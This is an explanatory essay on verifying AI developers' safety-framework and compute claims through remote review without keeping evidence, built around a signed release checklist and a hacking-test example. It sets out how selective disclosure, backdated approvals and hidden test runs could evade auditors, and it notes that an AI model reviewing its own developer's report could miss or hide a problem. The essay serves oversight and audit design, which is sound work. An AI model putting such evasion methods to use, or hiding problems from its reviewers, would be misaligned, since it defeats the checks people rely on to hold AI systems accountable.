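# Checking AI developers' compliance and compute claims by remote review, without holding the evidence

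## What it means to review evidence remotely without keeping it

AI companies make claims about their own conduct, such as that they tested a model before release or that a training run used no more than a certain amount of computing. Most of the records that would settle such claims are private, so an outsider can check a claim only if the company shows some of them. One way to do this is remote review, in which the outsider examines the evidence away from the company's premises, over a shared screen, by video, or in files that the company sends. The company making the claim is the *developer*, and the outside person or body checking it, whether an evaluator, an auditor or a regulator, is the *reviewer*.

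For example, a developer might tell the public that no model leaves the company until a senior executive has signed a release checklist. A reviewer asks to see the checklist for the latest model. On a video call, an employee shares a screen and scrolls through a two-page document, showing a column of ticked boxes, a signature and a date in March. The reviewer reads it and asks a question or two, but has no copy after the call ends.

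The reviewer now knows that on a certain day an employee displayed what looked like a signed checklist, and remembers roughly what was on it. This has some value because the developer has committed itself to a particular document in front of a witness, and if the document turns out to be fake, somebody told a specific lie on a known date. But the reviewer can't go back and check whose signature it was, or show the page to a colleague who knows what the seventh box should mean. If a reader doubts the finding, the reviewer can offer only a recollection.

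### Where the reviewer sits and what the reviewer keeps

Two separate choices shaped that call. They were where the reviewer worked, either remotely or on the developer's premises, and what the reviewer kept afterwards, whether nothing, notes, or copies. A remote review can leave the reviewer with more evidence than an on-site one, even though it sounds like the weaker arrangement. A reviewer who works from home and keeps the emailed checklist can reread it a year later, which isn't possible for someone who spends a week in the developer's office and leaves with nothing.

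The second reviewer lacks *custody*, which means holding evidence, or a full copy of it, so that the reviewer can re-examine it without the developer's help. The common methods of review can be arranged in a grid.

| | Reviewer at a distance | Reviewer on the developer's premises |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeps nothing** | Screen share or live video walkthrough, with no notes allowed | Reading in a closed room, with notes left behind |
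| **Keeps notes** | Screen share, live walkthrough or read-only data room, with notes allowed | Interviews and work on company computers, with notes taken away |
| **Keeps copies** | Emailed files, supplied images, a recorded walkthrough | Files that the developer lets the reviewer carry out |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes walkthroughs in its list of access types for future auditors of AI companies. In a walkthrough, the reviewer follows a process from its first step to its last, in person or by video. For the checklist, the reviewer might watch an employee open a release request, fill in the boxes and send the form for signature. The reviewer keeps no more from a live walkthrough than from a screen share. A recording of the walkthrough is a copy, but only of what the camera or the screen showed.

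Read-only data rooms, online folders whose documents the reviewer can open but not download, are harder to classify. They improve on a single call because the reviewer can return to the checklist as often as necessary while access lasts. But the reviewer doesn't have custody, because every rereading requires the permission of the developer, who still controls the folder and can replace a file or close the room.

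Supplied images cause a different confusion, because a reviewer can keep an image without having the original record. Suppose the developer emails a screenshot of the signed page instead of sharing a screen. The reviewer has custody of that screenshot and can keep it permanently. But the original is the record in the developer's own system, with its edit history and any data the signing software attached to the signature, and the reviewer can't learn from the screenshot anything it leaves out. A PDF exported for the review has the same problem, though less severely. It's therefore worth asking exactly what any retained file is a copy of.

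One real case in the on-site column dates from October 2026. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, received Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. This lets a reviewer see far more than any call would, but it doesn't by itself give them custody of the evidence, because files on a company's computers ordinarily stay there when the visitor leaves.

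An on-site reviewer may be allowed to use even less afterwards. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms that Apollo Research, another evaluator, announced for a team of six who will work within OpenAI for four months. Apollo can't publish information that rests on conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an employee told an Apollo researcher that the executive had signed the checklist without reading it, Apollo couldn't publish that on the employee's word alone. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal.

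Developers have reasons to let reviewers see evidence without keeping copies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information relevant to its safety work, such as details of compute and training, would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so Anthropic shows evaluators information that it won't show the public. Each copy an evaluator keeps is another place from which that information can leak. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study that Google supported, sorts the dangers of outside access into seven categories, including accidental exposure, compromised credentials and lingering access.

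These dangers are real. METR (2026) disclosed that someone had stolen one of its API keys, the codes that let a program call a company's models, and that it had alerted the AI company concerned. METR's own forensics and an outside consultant found no damage beyond the one key. Reviewers who hold confidential material can reduce the risk, though doing so takes effort. *How we protect confidential information* (METR, 2026) describes six confidentiality levels that staff mark on documents and message channels, technical barriers to accidental sharing, and separate compartments for sensitive projects, so that even colleagues don't see everything.

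How far security justifies refusing to hand over copies depends on the item. Most of the seven categories concern the model itself, and the theft of a model would be far worse than the leak of a two-page checklist. The checklist might name a test whose details would help an attacker, but the developer could black out that line and send the rest. Security is therefore a strong reason not to let the reviewer keep training code, but a rather weak reason not to let them keep any of the checklist.

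### Authenticity, integrity and completeness

Custody matters because it helps a reviewer establish three other properties of the evidence. A piece of evidence can have any one of them without the others.

*Authenticity* means that the evidence is what the developer says it is and comes from the stated source. The document on the screen might be a template that someone filled in that morning, a genuine checklist for a different model, or the right checklist signed by an assistant. Anyone with a web browser can change the words on a displayed page in under a minute without changing the underlying record. A reviewer who sees only the finished page has little beyond the employee's word to rule out these possibilities. A reviewer who watches the employee start from the login screen, search for the model by name and open the entry has somewhat stronger evidence, because faking it would require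 altering the system, not just the page.

Keeping a copy helps mainly by giving the reviewer time to have a specialist examine the signature or to compare the document with others from the same source. It doesn't prove that the file is genuine. Brundage and colleagues note that financial audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud, even though auditors have professional standards and wide access to records. A reviewer who spent twenty minutes on a call therefore shouldn't claim to have ruled out deliberate fraud.

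*Integrity* means that nobody has altered the evidence since a stated moment, and the choice of moment matters. Suppose the executive signed the release checklist in March with two boxes empty, the developer released the model, and an employee ticked the two boxes in April. The document on the screen is authentic, because it is the release checklist for that model and the signature is real. But it lacks integrity with respect to the date of signing, which is the date the developer's claim depends on. The page may show no sign of the change.

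A single viewing can't reveal such a change, because the reviewer has nothing to compare the document with. If the developer shows it again, a reviewer who took notes can make a rough comparison and might notice that there are now thirteen boxes instead of twelve. A reviewer with a copy can make an exact comparison, but a copy received in June can only reveal changes made after June, not the April edit. To check the earlier period, the reviewer needs a record from that time, such as an edit log or a fingerprint of the file.

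*Completeness* means that the developer has left out nothing that bears on the claim. The reviewer saw two pages, but there may have been a third listing exceptions the executive granted, an earlier checklist that another executive refused to sign, or a message thread in which an engineer objected that one of the tests had not finished. Each of these would change the meaning of the signed form, but the form itself would look the same.

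Holding the evidence helps least with this property, because a reviewer can have perfect copies of everything the developer sent and no idea what it didn't send. Being on site helps more, because a person inside the building can find things by chance, but only if the developer lets that person move around freely. OpenAI's arrangements of November 2026 show the difficulty. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company promised its four outside assessors access to things such as saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, as each evaluation requires. Yet in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack, the employees'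 messaging tool. If the objecting engineer's thread exists, it would be there.

Apollo's researchers must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to further employees and that a process exists for getting company statements about what they learn informally. This is only a partial answer, because a request works for gaps the assessor already suspects, while Von Arx's point was that employees tell an outsider about gaps the outsider hasn't thought of.

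Some omissions do less harm because everyone knows about them. At Anthropic, METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, and readers of its findings can allow for that. The missing third page of the checklist does more harm because neither the reviewer nor the reader knows to allow for it.

Authenticity, integrity and completeness are properties of the record, so a checklist could have all three and still be wrong about the world. An executive's signature shows that the executive vouched for the tests, but not that anyone ran them properly. The model may also have changed since March. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer modifies its systems.

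### Who now asks for outside review

Few people had a practical stake in these distinctions until the autumn of 2026. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would give outsiders similar access, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported. Six days later more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter asking that such evaluators be "meaningfully independent". Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture, METR followed in October, and OpenAI named its four assessors in November.

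A second source of demand is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary promises that six companies signed on 29 September. It contains four layers of controls and audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Officials and signatories set dates in early December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the end of January. Illinois law goes further, requiring annual audits from 2028.

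Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Developers also decide how much time evaluators get. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, disclosed that it had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model, while a voluntary standard among evaluators describes 20 or more as often necessary. Putting six people in an office for four months is an expensive way to check one company. If auditors have to do this every year and for more developers, much of the work will probably move to calls and shared files, where the questions about the checklist are plainest.

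There is little direct experience to draw on. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that they knew of no established precedent for outside assessment of an AI company's internal processes or risk culture. The deepest access they knew of was model testing, limited non-public documentation, some of the models' written reasoning, one staff interview and private attestations by companies to specific claims. The embedded teams have since gone beyond that. METR has also published reviews of developers' own documents, including one in October 2025 for which it read an unredacted Anthropic report assessing the risk of sabotage by the company's models.

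The closest example to the checklist on the screen comes from a METR report that OpenAI looked over before publication. Lucas Sato of METR explained that the public version omitted details and specific language about an "assurance checklist", and that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone. The public had to take METR's word about a document it couldn't read.

No published review of an AI developer appears to have relied on documents shown over a shared screen or on a video walkthrough. This is weak evidence about actual practice, because evaluators almost always work under confidential contracts and can cite internal documents without saying whether they received a copy or only saw them on screen. For now, evidence about how well remote review works has to come from on-site and shared-document reviews of AI developers, and from remote inspection in other sectors.

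## Turning a claim into statements that can be checked

A signed checklist is a specific thing to ask for, but developers also make much broader claims, such as "we followed our safety framework before releasing this model". A safety framework is a company's own set of rules for keeping severe risks from its models, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, at a level it considers acceptable. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies had published one by May 2025.

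No single document could confirm that claim as it stands. It doesn't specify a test, date or person, so a reviewer who asks only for "the evidence" will see whatever the developer considers relevant. The reviewer should break the claim into smaller statements before the first call, because anyone who waits until afterwards will be tempted to write statements that fit the documents.

### One claim, five statements

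Suppose the framework requires the company to give every new model 50 hacking tasks before release. If the model solves 20 or more, the company must add safeguards before releasing it. The head of safety must also approve each release. The company released its latest model on 20 March and reports that the model solved 17 tasks. The claim "We followed our safety framework" then contains at least five statements.

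| Statement | Evidence that would confirm it | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The company ran the hacking test | The model's recorded answers to all 50 tasks, with the log of the run that produced them | A log in which the run stops after 31 tasks, or answers copied from an older model's test |
| It tested the version it released | A fingerprint of the tested model file that matches the file now serving customers | Two fingerprints that differ, or a record of further training after the test |
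| It finished the test before 20 March | Timestamps from a system that the testing team can't edit | A log in which the last task runs on 24 March |
| The model scored below a threshold set in advance | The scores, and a copy of the framework that is older than the test and contains the number 20 | An edit history in which the threshold rises from 15 to 20 after the score of 17 came in |
| The head of safety approved the release | An approval entered from that person's own account before 20 March, which the person confirms when asked | An approval from an assistant's account, or one dated after the release |

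It helps to fill in the right-hand column first. If the reviewer can't think of anything that would refute a statement, the statement is too vague to check. The column also changes what the reviewer asks to see. A reviewer looking only for confirmation would open the current framework, compare its figure of 20 with 17 and stop there. Realising that a late change to the threshold would refute the claim leads the reviewer to ask for the edit history as well.

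The word "version" needs a definition too. Brundage and colleagues describe a problem they call configuration drift, in which a company keeps the same model file but changes what surrounds it, such as the filters on its answers, its standing instructions or the tools it can use. Small changes like these can make a product much easier to misuse. Matching fingerprints would therefore show that customers are getting the tested file, but the product could still differ from the one tested. The reviewer has to decide whether the claim is about the file or the product, and write that down.

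All five statements could be true and the claim still false, because a real framework contains many more commitments than these. The reviewer needs the full list, and some commitments on it can't be split into checkable statements. Homewood and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that it "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions. No conduct could break that commitment. They suggest that companies replace such clauses with conditions that would trigger the consultation. Until a company does so, an accurate review would record that nobody can determine compliance with that commitment, rather than marking it as met.

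Even a perfect score would not show whether the framework is any good. A model that solves 17 of those tasks may already be dangerous. Homewood and colleagues call examining that question an adequacy review, and distinguish it from a compliance review.

Homewood and colleagues describe three ways to grade compliance once someone has listed the commitments. The first is to grade each commitment as written, which is cheap and easy for outsiders to follow but leaves a lot to interpretation. The second is for the company, or a firm it hires, to turn each commitment into an objective with several *controls*, which are specific policies or measures that a reviewer can mark yes or no. In their mock example, the objective is to keep a model's safety case (a structured argument that the model is safe enough) accurate after release. The controls include naming two people to monitor the safety case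 and holding a meeting about it after each release, and the reviewer tests a random set of the controls. The third is to use a process maturity framework, grading each process on a five-step scale from "reactive" to "optimized". They think this probably goes further than a compliance review needs to.

Controls come closest to the five statements in the table. Their weakness is that the developer, or a firm it pays, usually writes them. A company could name two monitors who never open the safety case and still get a yes. So for each control, the reviewer should ask whether a yes would leave doubt that the objective has been met and, if so, add their own statement.

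### Why some statements are harder to check

The easiest statements to check are claims that a document exists, because one authentic example proves them. If the reviewer sees a framework from January that sets a threshold of 20, and has good reason to think it genuine, they can conclude that the company had set that threshold by January.

It's harder to show that people followed a procedure. Documents usually describe what staff are supposed to do, or record that somebody said they did it. The head of safety might approve something after careful discussion or as one of forty quick clicks, and the entry in the system would look the same. The reviewer has to trace at least one real case from start to finish and talk to the people involved.

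When a claim includes a quantity, the arithmetic is the easiest part to check and the least important. Anyone can count 17 ticks on a shared screen. To check that the ticks are right, the reviewer must read the model's answers and understand the scoring rule. Interpreting the total also requires knowing how hard the developer tried to get good answers from the model. Claims about how much computing a training run used have the same structure, but the numbers are far larger and the inputs are harder to see.

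Statements that something did not happen are the hardest to check. In our example, the developer's claim implies several of these without spelling them out: that the company didn't run the test repeatedly and report the lowest score, that it didn't release another version without testing it, and that nobody overruled an engineer who objected.

Suppose the company ran the hacking test four times and the model solved 22, 17, 24 and 21 tasks. On the call, an employee shows the run with 17. The log is authentic and unaltered, and it supports every statement in the table. Keeping a copy wouldn't help, because the evidence against the claim is in the other three logs. Showing more runs wouldn't solve the problem as long as the reviewer didn't know how many there had been.

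One good record can show that something happened, but showing that something didn't happen requires all the records. No selection of documents, however large or well chosen, can replace the full set. A single record can refute a negative statement, but the developer decides what to show on the screen and will rarely choose that record.

Financial auditors have long made this distinction. When a company's managers present its accounts as fair, they make several assertions at once. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States, and its standard on evidence, *AS 1105*, lists the existence of assets and the completeness of transactions as separate assertions. Checks of existence and completeness run in opposite directions. To check that a reported test run exists, the reviewer starts from the report and looks for the log.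 To check that the reports are complete, the reviewer has to start from the company's machines, find every run they carried out, and look for the matching reports.

AS 1105 also bars auditors from projecting results from hand-picked items onto the remaining items, even when the auditor chose them. Random sampling allows a projection, but only onto the list from which the reviewer drew the sample, so it cannot reveal runs that are missing from that list.

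Reviewers therefore have to check completeness against information that the developer didn't select for the review. For the hacking test, this could be a bill from a cloud provider or a count of jobs from the software that assigns work to the company's chips. For the highest levels of confidence, Brundage and colleagues propose compute accounting, or matching all the computing a developer could have done against the work it declares. They also suggest comparing private documents with public ones, and offering protected channels and rewards to employees who report what the company withheld.

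### How auditors rank evidence

Several kinds of evidence might support each statement on the reviewer's list. Auditing standards help here because they compare kinds of evidence by reliability. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) maintains ISA 500, the international counterpart of AS 1105. The existing standard still applies while the board revises it. The board's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) is open for comment until 15 December 2026, and its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) gives the last quarter of 2027 as the target for the final text.

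CPA Ireland, a professional body for accountants, summarizes the ISA 500 guidance as five comparisons. Evidence from outside the company is more reliable than evidence from inside it. Inside evidence is more reliable if the company has effective controls over it. Evidence the auditor generates is more reliable than evidence the client generates, documents are more reliable than spoken answers, and originals are more reliable than copies. AS 1105 contains similar comparisons, and adds that questioning a company's staff is never enough by itself to conclude that a control works.

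Neither standard arranges everything on one ladder, and these are general tendencies with exceptions. Still, for the statement that the company ran the hacking test, they suggest roughly this order:

1. The reviewer runs the test on the model and gets a similar score.
2. An outside laboratory that ran the test confirms the result directly to the reviewer.
3. The reviewer examines the original log in the developer's system.
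4. The reviewer examines an exported copy of the log.
5. An employee tells the reviewer that the test took place.

A screen share ranks lower on this list than it might seem to, because the reviewer sees only a picture of a company log. An employee chose and opened the log, and the picture reached the reviewer through equipment that the company controls. In AS 1105's terms, this is inspection of company-produced information, and its reliability depends on controls that the reviewer usually hasn't tested.

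A finished page on a shared screen is therefore better evidence than a spoken answer, because the developer has had to produce something specific, but worse than an exported copy, because the reviewer doesn't have time to examine the content. A session in which the reviewer directs the employee's searches is harder to rank, and may be stronger evidence of authenticity than an emailed file.

Such a session also includes some observation, the auditors' term for watching other people carry out a process. Under AS 1105, observation is limited because it provides evidence only about the moment of watching and because people may behave differently when watched. Homewood and colleagues expect that staff at AI companies might likewise temporarily change how they work around a scheduled review.

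On a call, the reviewer can test a control as well as read a page. AS 1105 requires auditors who rely on company-produced information to test either its accuracy and completeness or the controls over them. For example, the reviewer could ask someone from the testing team to try to change the timestamp on the log. If the system blocks the change, the timestamp is more trustworthy, although someone with an administrator's account might still be able to change it.

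Documents from outside the company need some care when the company supplies them. Suppose the outside laboratory sent its report to the developer, and the developer shows it on the screen. The report looks like independent evidence, but the company under review has handled it. A recent amendment to AS 1105 requires auditors to find out how the company received and stored such a file, and to test either whether the company modified it or the controls over its handling. The rule applies to audits of fiscal years that begin on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, 2025). A reviewer of an AI developer can more simply write to the laboratory.

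Spoken answers also vary in reliability. ICPAK's *Audit Evidence*, a manual from Kenya's accountancy institute, notes that evidence from inside a company may be more reliable when it comes from several different people, or from an employee with no financial interest. The second condition is hard to meet at a company that pays its staff partly in shares, but the first is easy to meet. The reviewer can ask two members of the testing team, on separate calls, how many times they ran the test.

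AS 1105 states that more evidence of the same type doesn't compensate for poor quality. For the reviewer, thirty pages on a shared screen have the same weakness as one if the same employee chose them all.

### How much confidence a review can support

Readers of the finished report need to know how strong the evidence was overall. Brundage and colleagues explain that reviewers in other industries state whether they are giving *limited* or *reasonable* assurance, and that reasonable assurance implies more confidence. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for AI companies. The cost figures in the table are loose estimates that they call very uncertain.

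| Level | Typical access | Duration | Estimated cost | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1, limited** | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents; interviews with key staff; signed company statements | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Capabilities that take sophisticated methods to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems or training runs; any deliberate concealment |
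| **AAL-2, moderate** | Partial access to model internals; samples of training and testing logs; records of decisions and of computing use; interviews across teams | Months at least | $1 million or more | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| **AAL-3, high** | Full access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision; continuous monitoring | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Deception that involves compromised monitoring or collusion between several parties; compromised hardware supply chains |
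| **AAL-4, very high** | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; inspection of model weights and training data; short-notice visits by several independent teams | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Completely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they judged AAL-3 to be at least very difficult and AAL-4 to be infeasible.

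The sample conclusions for each level help show where the hacking test belongs. At AAL-1, an auditor might write that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor might write that they reproduced the company's evaluations and confirmed that staff followed the release gate, the approval step before a model goes out. The AAL-2 conclusion nearly matches the claim in our example, that the company followed its framework before release, so that claim needs the second level even though it sounds routine. The negative statements it implies need a higher level, because undisclosed training runs are first listed as detectable at AAL-3, and then only with adequate compute accounting.

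A review that consists only of screen shares falls at AAL-1 or below. Brundage and colleagues write that auditors at AAL-1 take company statements "largely at face value". Many of these are written representations, which the developer has signed but the reviewer has not independently confirmed. But an AAL-1 auditor also spends weeks running private tests on the model, and the results don't depend on the company's word. A screen-share reviewer has no equivalent tests, so the review falls below AAL-1 for statements about what the model can do.

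Without support from other evidence, remote review can reach about AAL-1, even for statements about how the company behaves. The case for a higher level is that, over a series of calls, a reviewer could see release checklists, escalation logs and decision records, all of which Brundage and colleagues list among the materials for AAL-2. But the levels differ in how far the auditor relies on the company. At AAL-2 the auditor bases conclusions mainly on evidence gathered directly over months, and reruns some of the company's tests. A remote reviewer sees records that the company has selected and shows on its own screen, and so still depends on the company's good faith.

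The levels describe whole audits, so a single label would hide differences in the strength of evidence for each statement. In our example, the reviewer might have strong evidence for the date of the test (from the cloud provider, say) but only an employee's word that the company tested the right version. It would be more informative to grade each statement separately and give the whole claim the grade of its weakest essential statement.

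Assurance is also different from access, though the two are easy to confuse. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) define three access levels, AL1 to AL3, whose names could be mistaken for assurance levels. They describe how much model access, information and time a developer gives an evaluator, not how much confidence the result deserves. An evaluator with complete access may not learn much in four days, and Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators still tend to get days rather than weeks, and often can't verify the information they receive.

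### Who should do the checking

The five statements call for different skills. An accountant could check the date of the approval as well as anyone, but might not notice that the hacking tasks were too easy. Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of organisation that could review compliance. The Big Four accounting firms score low on knowledge of AI and high on everything else. Specialist AI evaluators such as METR score high on AI expertise but low on experience of compliance reviews. That low rating predates some of METR's published reviews of developers' documents. Consulting firms score low on both AI expertise and compliance experience, but high on handling sensitive information. AI audit firms, security audit firms and law firms fall in between, each with its own gaps.

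They therefore favour having a Big Four firm hire an evaluator or other specialists as subcontractors. Anthropic chose Accenture, a consulting firm, and then METR, an evaluator. On these ratings, METR supplies the AI expertise that Accenture lacks, but neither has much background in compliance reviews.

The choice of reviewer also depends on what the reviewer will see. Homewood and colleagues sort sources of information into four tiers:

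- **Structural** sources show how a company means to govern itself, and include organisation charts, board minutes and written representations.
- **Procedural** sources include process documents, internal reports and approval emails.
- **Operational** sources include staff interviews, message threads and walkthroughs.
- **Technical** sources include system logs, test results and the model itself.

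Their cheapest package has a Big Four firm grade the framework as written, using only structural sources, whenever the company finds it convenient. The company would publicly acknowledge the review but would not have to delay anything if the result was bad. Their most thorough package adds specialists, all four tiers and detailed controls. The review repeats every 12 months, and the company publishes a summary and holds back certain actions, such as a release, until it complies in key areas. They think leading companies could manage the cheapest package, or one midway between the two, for a first review.

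For the hacking test, the package that is easiest to provide would establish very little. An organisation chart shows that the company has a head of safety, and a written representation shows that someone signed a statement. The evidence that the test ran on the released version is in the technical tier, where Homewood and colleagues rate almost everything as highly confidential. Developers are least likely to hand over copies of these records. This is the best argument for screen sharing, since a reviewer may learn more from a brief look at the original log than from a permanent copy of the organisation chart.

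Experiments can help determine whether a reviewer can trade one kind of access for another. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated three audit tasks and varied how much of a model's internal workings the auditor could see, how many queries the auditor could make, and how much computing power the auditor's own detection tool had. Where two mixes of these resources gave equally good results, an auditor could accept less of one in return for more of another.

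The answer depended on the task. For estimating whether a model treats two groups differently, extra queries and computing power mattered more than seeing inside the model. For detecting lies by large language models, initial access to the model's internals was crucial and further access added little. In the remaining task, which is the closest to document review, a developer reports a model's response to a query, and the auditor must decide whether it's the real response or one the model gave to a different input. Access to the model's internals was decisive here. A reviewer who sees a genuine log and has to work out whether it belongs to the right model is in a similar position, and the result suggests that looking at more outputs the developer chooses is a poor way to catch a substitution.

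The comparison is loose, because that experiment used 1,500 small classifiers that the researchers had trained themselves, and no documents. Goyal and colleagues say that others could extend their method to documentation and logs, which would begin to show how a retained copy compares with an hour of screen sharing as evidence. In the meantime, a developer that won't release copies could offer other things instead. It could let the reviewer choose which test runs to open, or let them try a few of the hacking tasks on the released model. Either would strengthen the evidence for the score of 17, but the reviewer still wouldn't know how many other runs there were.

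## Agreeing what the reviewer may see, note and publish

Once the reviewer knows which statements to check, the two sides should agree, before their first call, on what the developer will show and on what conditions. If they wait, the developer will know which findings are unfavourable, and nobody else will be able to tell an ordinary request for confidentiality from an attempt to hide those findings.

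### What developers protect

Developers mostly want to protect trade secrets, security details, personal data and hazardous information. All four could appear in the records of the hacking test, in which the model solved 17 of 50 tasks, below the threshold of 20.

The trade secrets would be details of how the company trained the model. A competitor learning them would do harm, which justifies limiting what the reviewer publishes and who does the reviewing, but not hiding the details from a reviewer who keeps them private and doesn't work for a rival. In October 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were worried about evaluators' staff taking proprietary information to rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and preventing evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

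Most secrets also lose value with age. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors. Under one of these contracts, the duty of confidentiality generally ends two years after disclosure, but trade secrets stay protected for as long as they remain trade secrets.

A security detail might be the name of the server that stores the model, or of the account that can edit the test logs. Such details justify limits on copying, but the developer can usually black them out in any copy and show the full version on a screen.

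The developer can often mask personal data with a code for each person. If it keeps each person's code the same throughout, the reviewer can still tell whether the person who ran the test also approved the release. But the reviewer can't check that the head of safety gave the approval if the head of safety's name is masked.

Hazardous information justifies the strictest limits. The model's answers to the hacking tasks might contain working attack code, so the developer could reasonably show them only to a few people with the right expertise, allow no copies, and ask the reviewer to publish only a conclusion. But the scores, the dates and the number of runs aren't hazardous, so these limits should apply to very little of the material.

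Limits are hardest to agree when the reviewer needs the same information the developer wants to keep secret, such as the amount of computing used in a training run. Someone with knowledge of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that important intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. The reviewer should ask the developer for a specific reason for each restriction, because the label "confidential" could cover any of these concerns and doesn't show which limit would address it.

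### Seeing, copying, noting and publishing

If the developer won't show the log of the hacking test, the reviewer can't reach a finding that depends on it. If the developer shows the log but doesn't allow a copy, the reviewer can reach a finding but won't hold the evidence for it.

If a developer bans notes, the reviewer can't tell whether the log shown the second time is the same one, because nobody can remember 50 results and their timestamps. The ban is also hard to justify, because a list of file names, times and scores reveals very little about how a company builds its models. If a developer will make only one concession, permission to take notes of this kind is probably the best one to ask for.

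Limits on publication don't change what the reviewer knows, but they do affect everyone who relies on the review. Their effect depends heavily on whether they cover the evidence or the conclusion. Suppose reviewers check ten companies and find that four broke their own rules. If each company can block publication of the evidence, the public gets ten conclusions that it has to take on trust. If each can block the conclusion, the public may see only the six favourable reviews, which would be accurate but give a misleading picture of the industry.

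A contract can also restrict the reviewer's own work. In the excerpts that OpenAI published, confidential information includes the assessor's work product and the terms of the agreement. Assessors could publish research only after OpenAI had reviewed and approved it in writing. An assessor who kept notes would still need permission to use them, and might also need permission to tell readers about the restriction. OpenAI has since made these terms public, which at least lets readers take them into account.

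### Ways of giving access

Developers can choose from several channels, and often combine them.

| Channel | What the reviewer gains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Redacted copy | Custody of the visible text | The reviewer can't judge whether the hidden passages matter |
| Unredacted copy under a confidentiality agreement | Custody of the whole document, and the ability to judge redactions | The developer may control what the reviewer publishes |
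| Monitored laptop | Time to read and search without a call | The developer can see which files the reviewer opens, and can take the laptop back |
| Read-only screen | A look at records the developer would never copy | No custody, and often no choice of page |
| Work on premises | Conversations with staff and access to live systems | Files stay behind, and employees may be watching |
| Small cleared team | Access to the most sensitive material | Colleagues can't check the team's reasoning |
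| AI reviewer inside the company | A search of more records than people could read, without any outsider seeing them | Outsiders have to trust the company's arrangements and the model |

Monitoring the reviewer's activity can show the developer what the reviewer suspects. For example, a developer that sees the reviewer open the edit history of the threshold three times can prepare an explanation. Some monitoring is still reasonable for material that would be dangerous if stolen. The agreement could reserve the monitoring records for the security team and keep them from the people under review.

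An unredacted copy is the best of these channels for a document such as a risk report, especially when the public gets a redacted version, because the reviewer can compare the two and tell readers whether the missing passages would have changed anything. Developers rarely release raw logs and test answers, so the reviewer more often has to view them on a screen, visit the developer, or use a secure enclave to analyse the data without taking it away.

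### An AI reviewer and the people behind it

In August 2026, Anthropic tried the last channel in the table. Before publishing a report on the risks from its models, it gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code. It asked the model whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

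The model's review began by acknowledging a conflict of interest, since a Claude model was reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It called the section it examined candid and largely faithful, but made three criticisms. The first was that one section was more reassuring than the full record supported. The second was that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly. The third was that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that the model considered among the most informative about alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend), when it could have published a more abstract account. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, adding that the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail given more time.

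An outside reader could not have learned from the redacted report how important the missing incident was. The model could also search Slack, which none of OpenAI's four assessors can read.

The reader has to take a lot on trust. Anthropic trained the reviewer, wrote its instructions, decided which records it could search and published its answer. The reader also has to trust the model, although the report was partly about whether Anthropic's models can be trusted. The three criticisms are fairly good evidence because they went against the company's interest. The favourable overall verdict is much weaker evidence, since a model that missed or hid a problem would have reached the same verdict.

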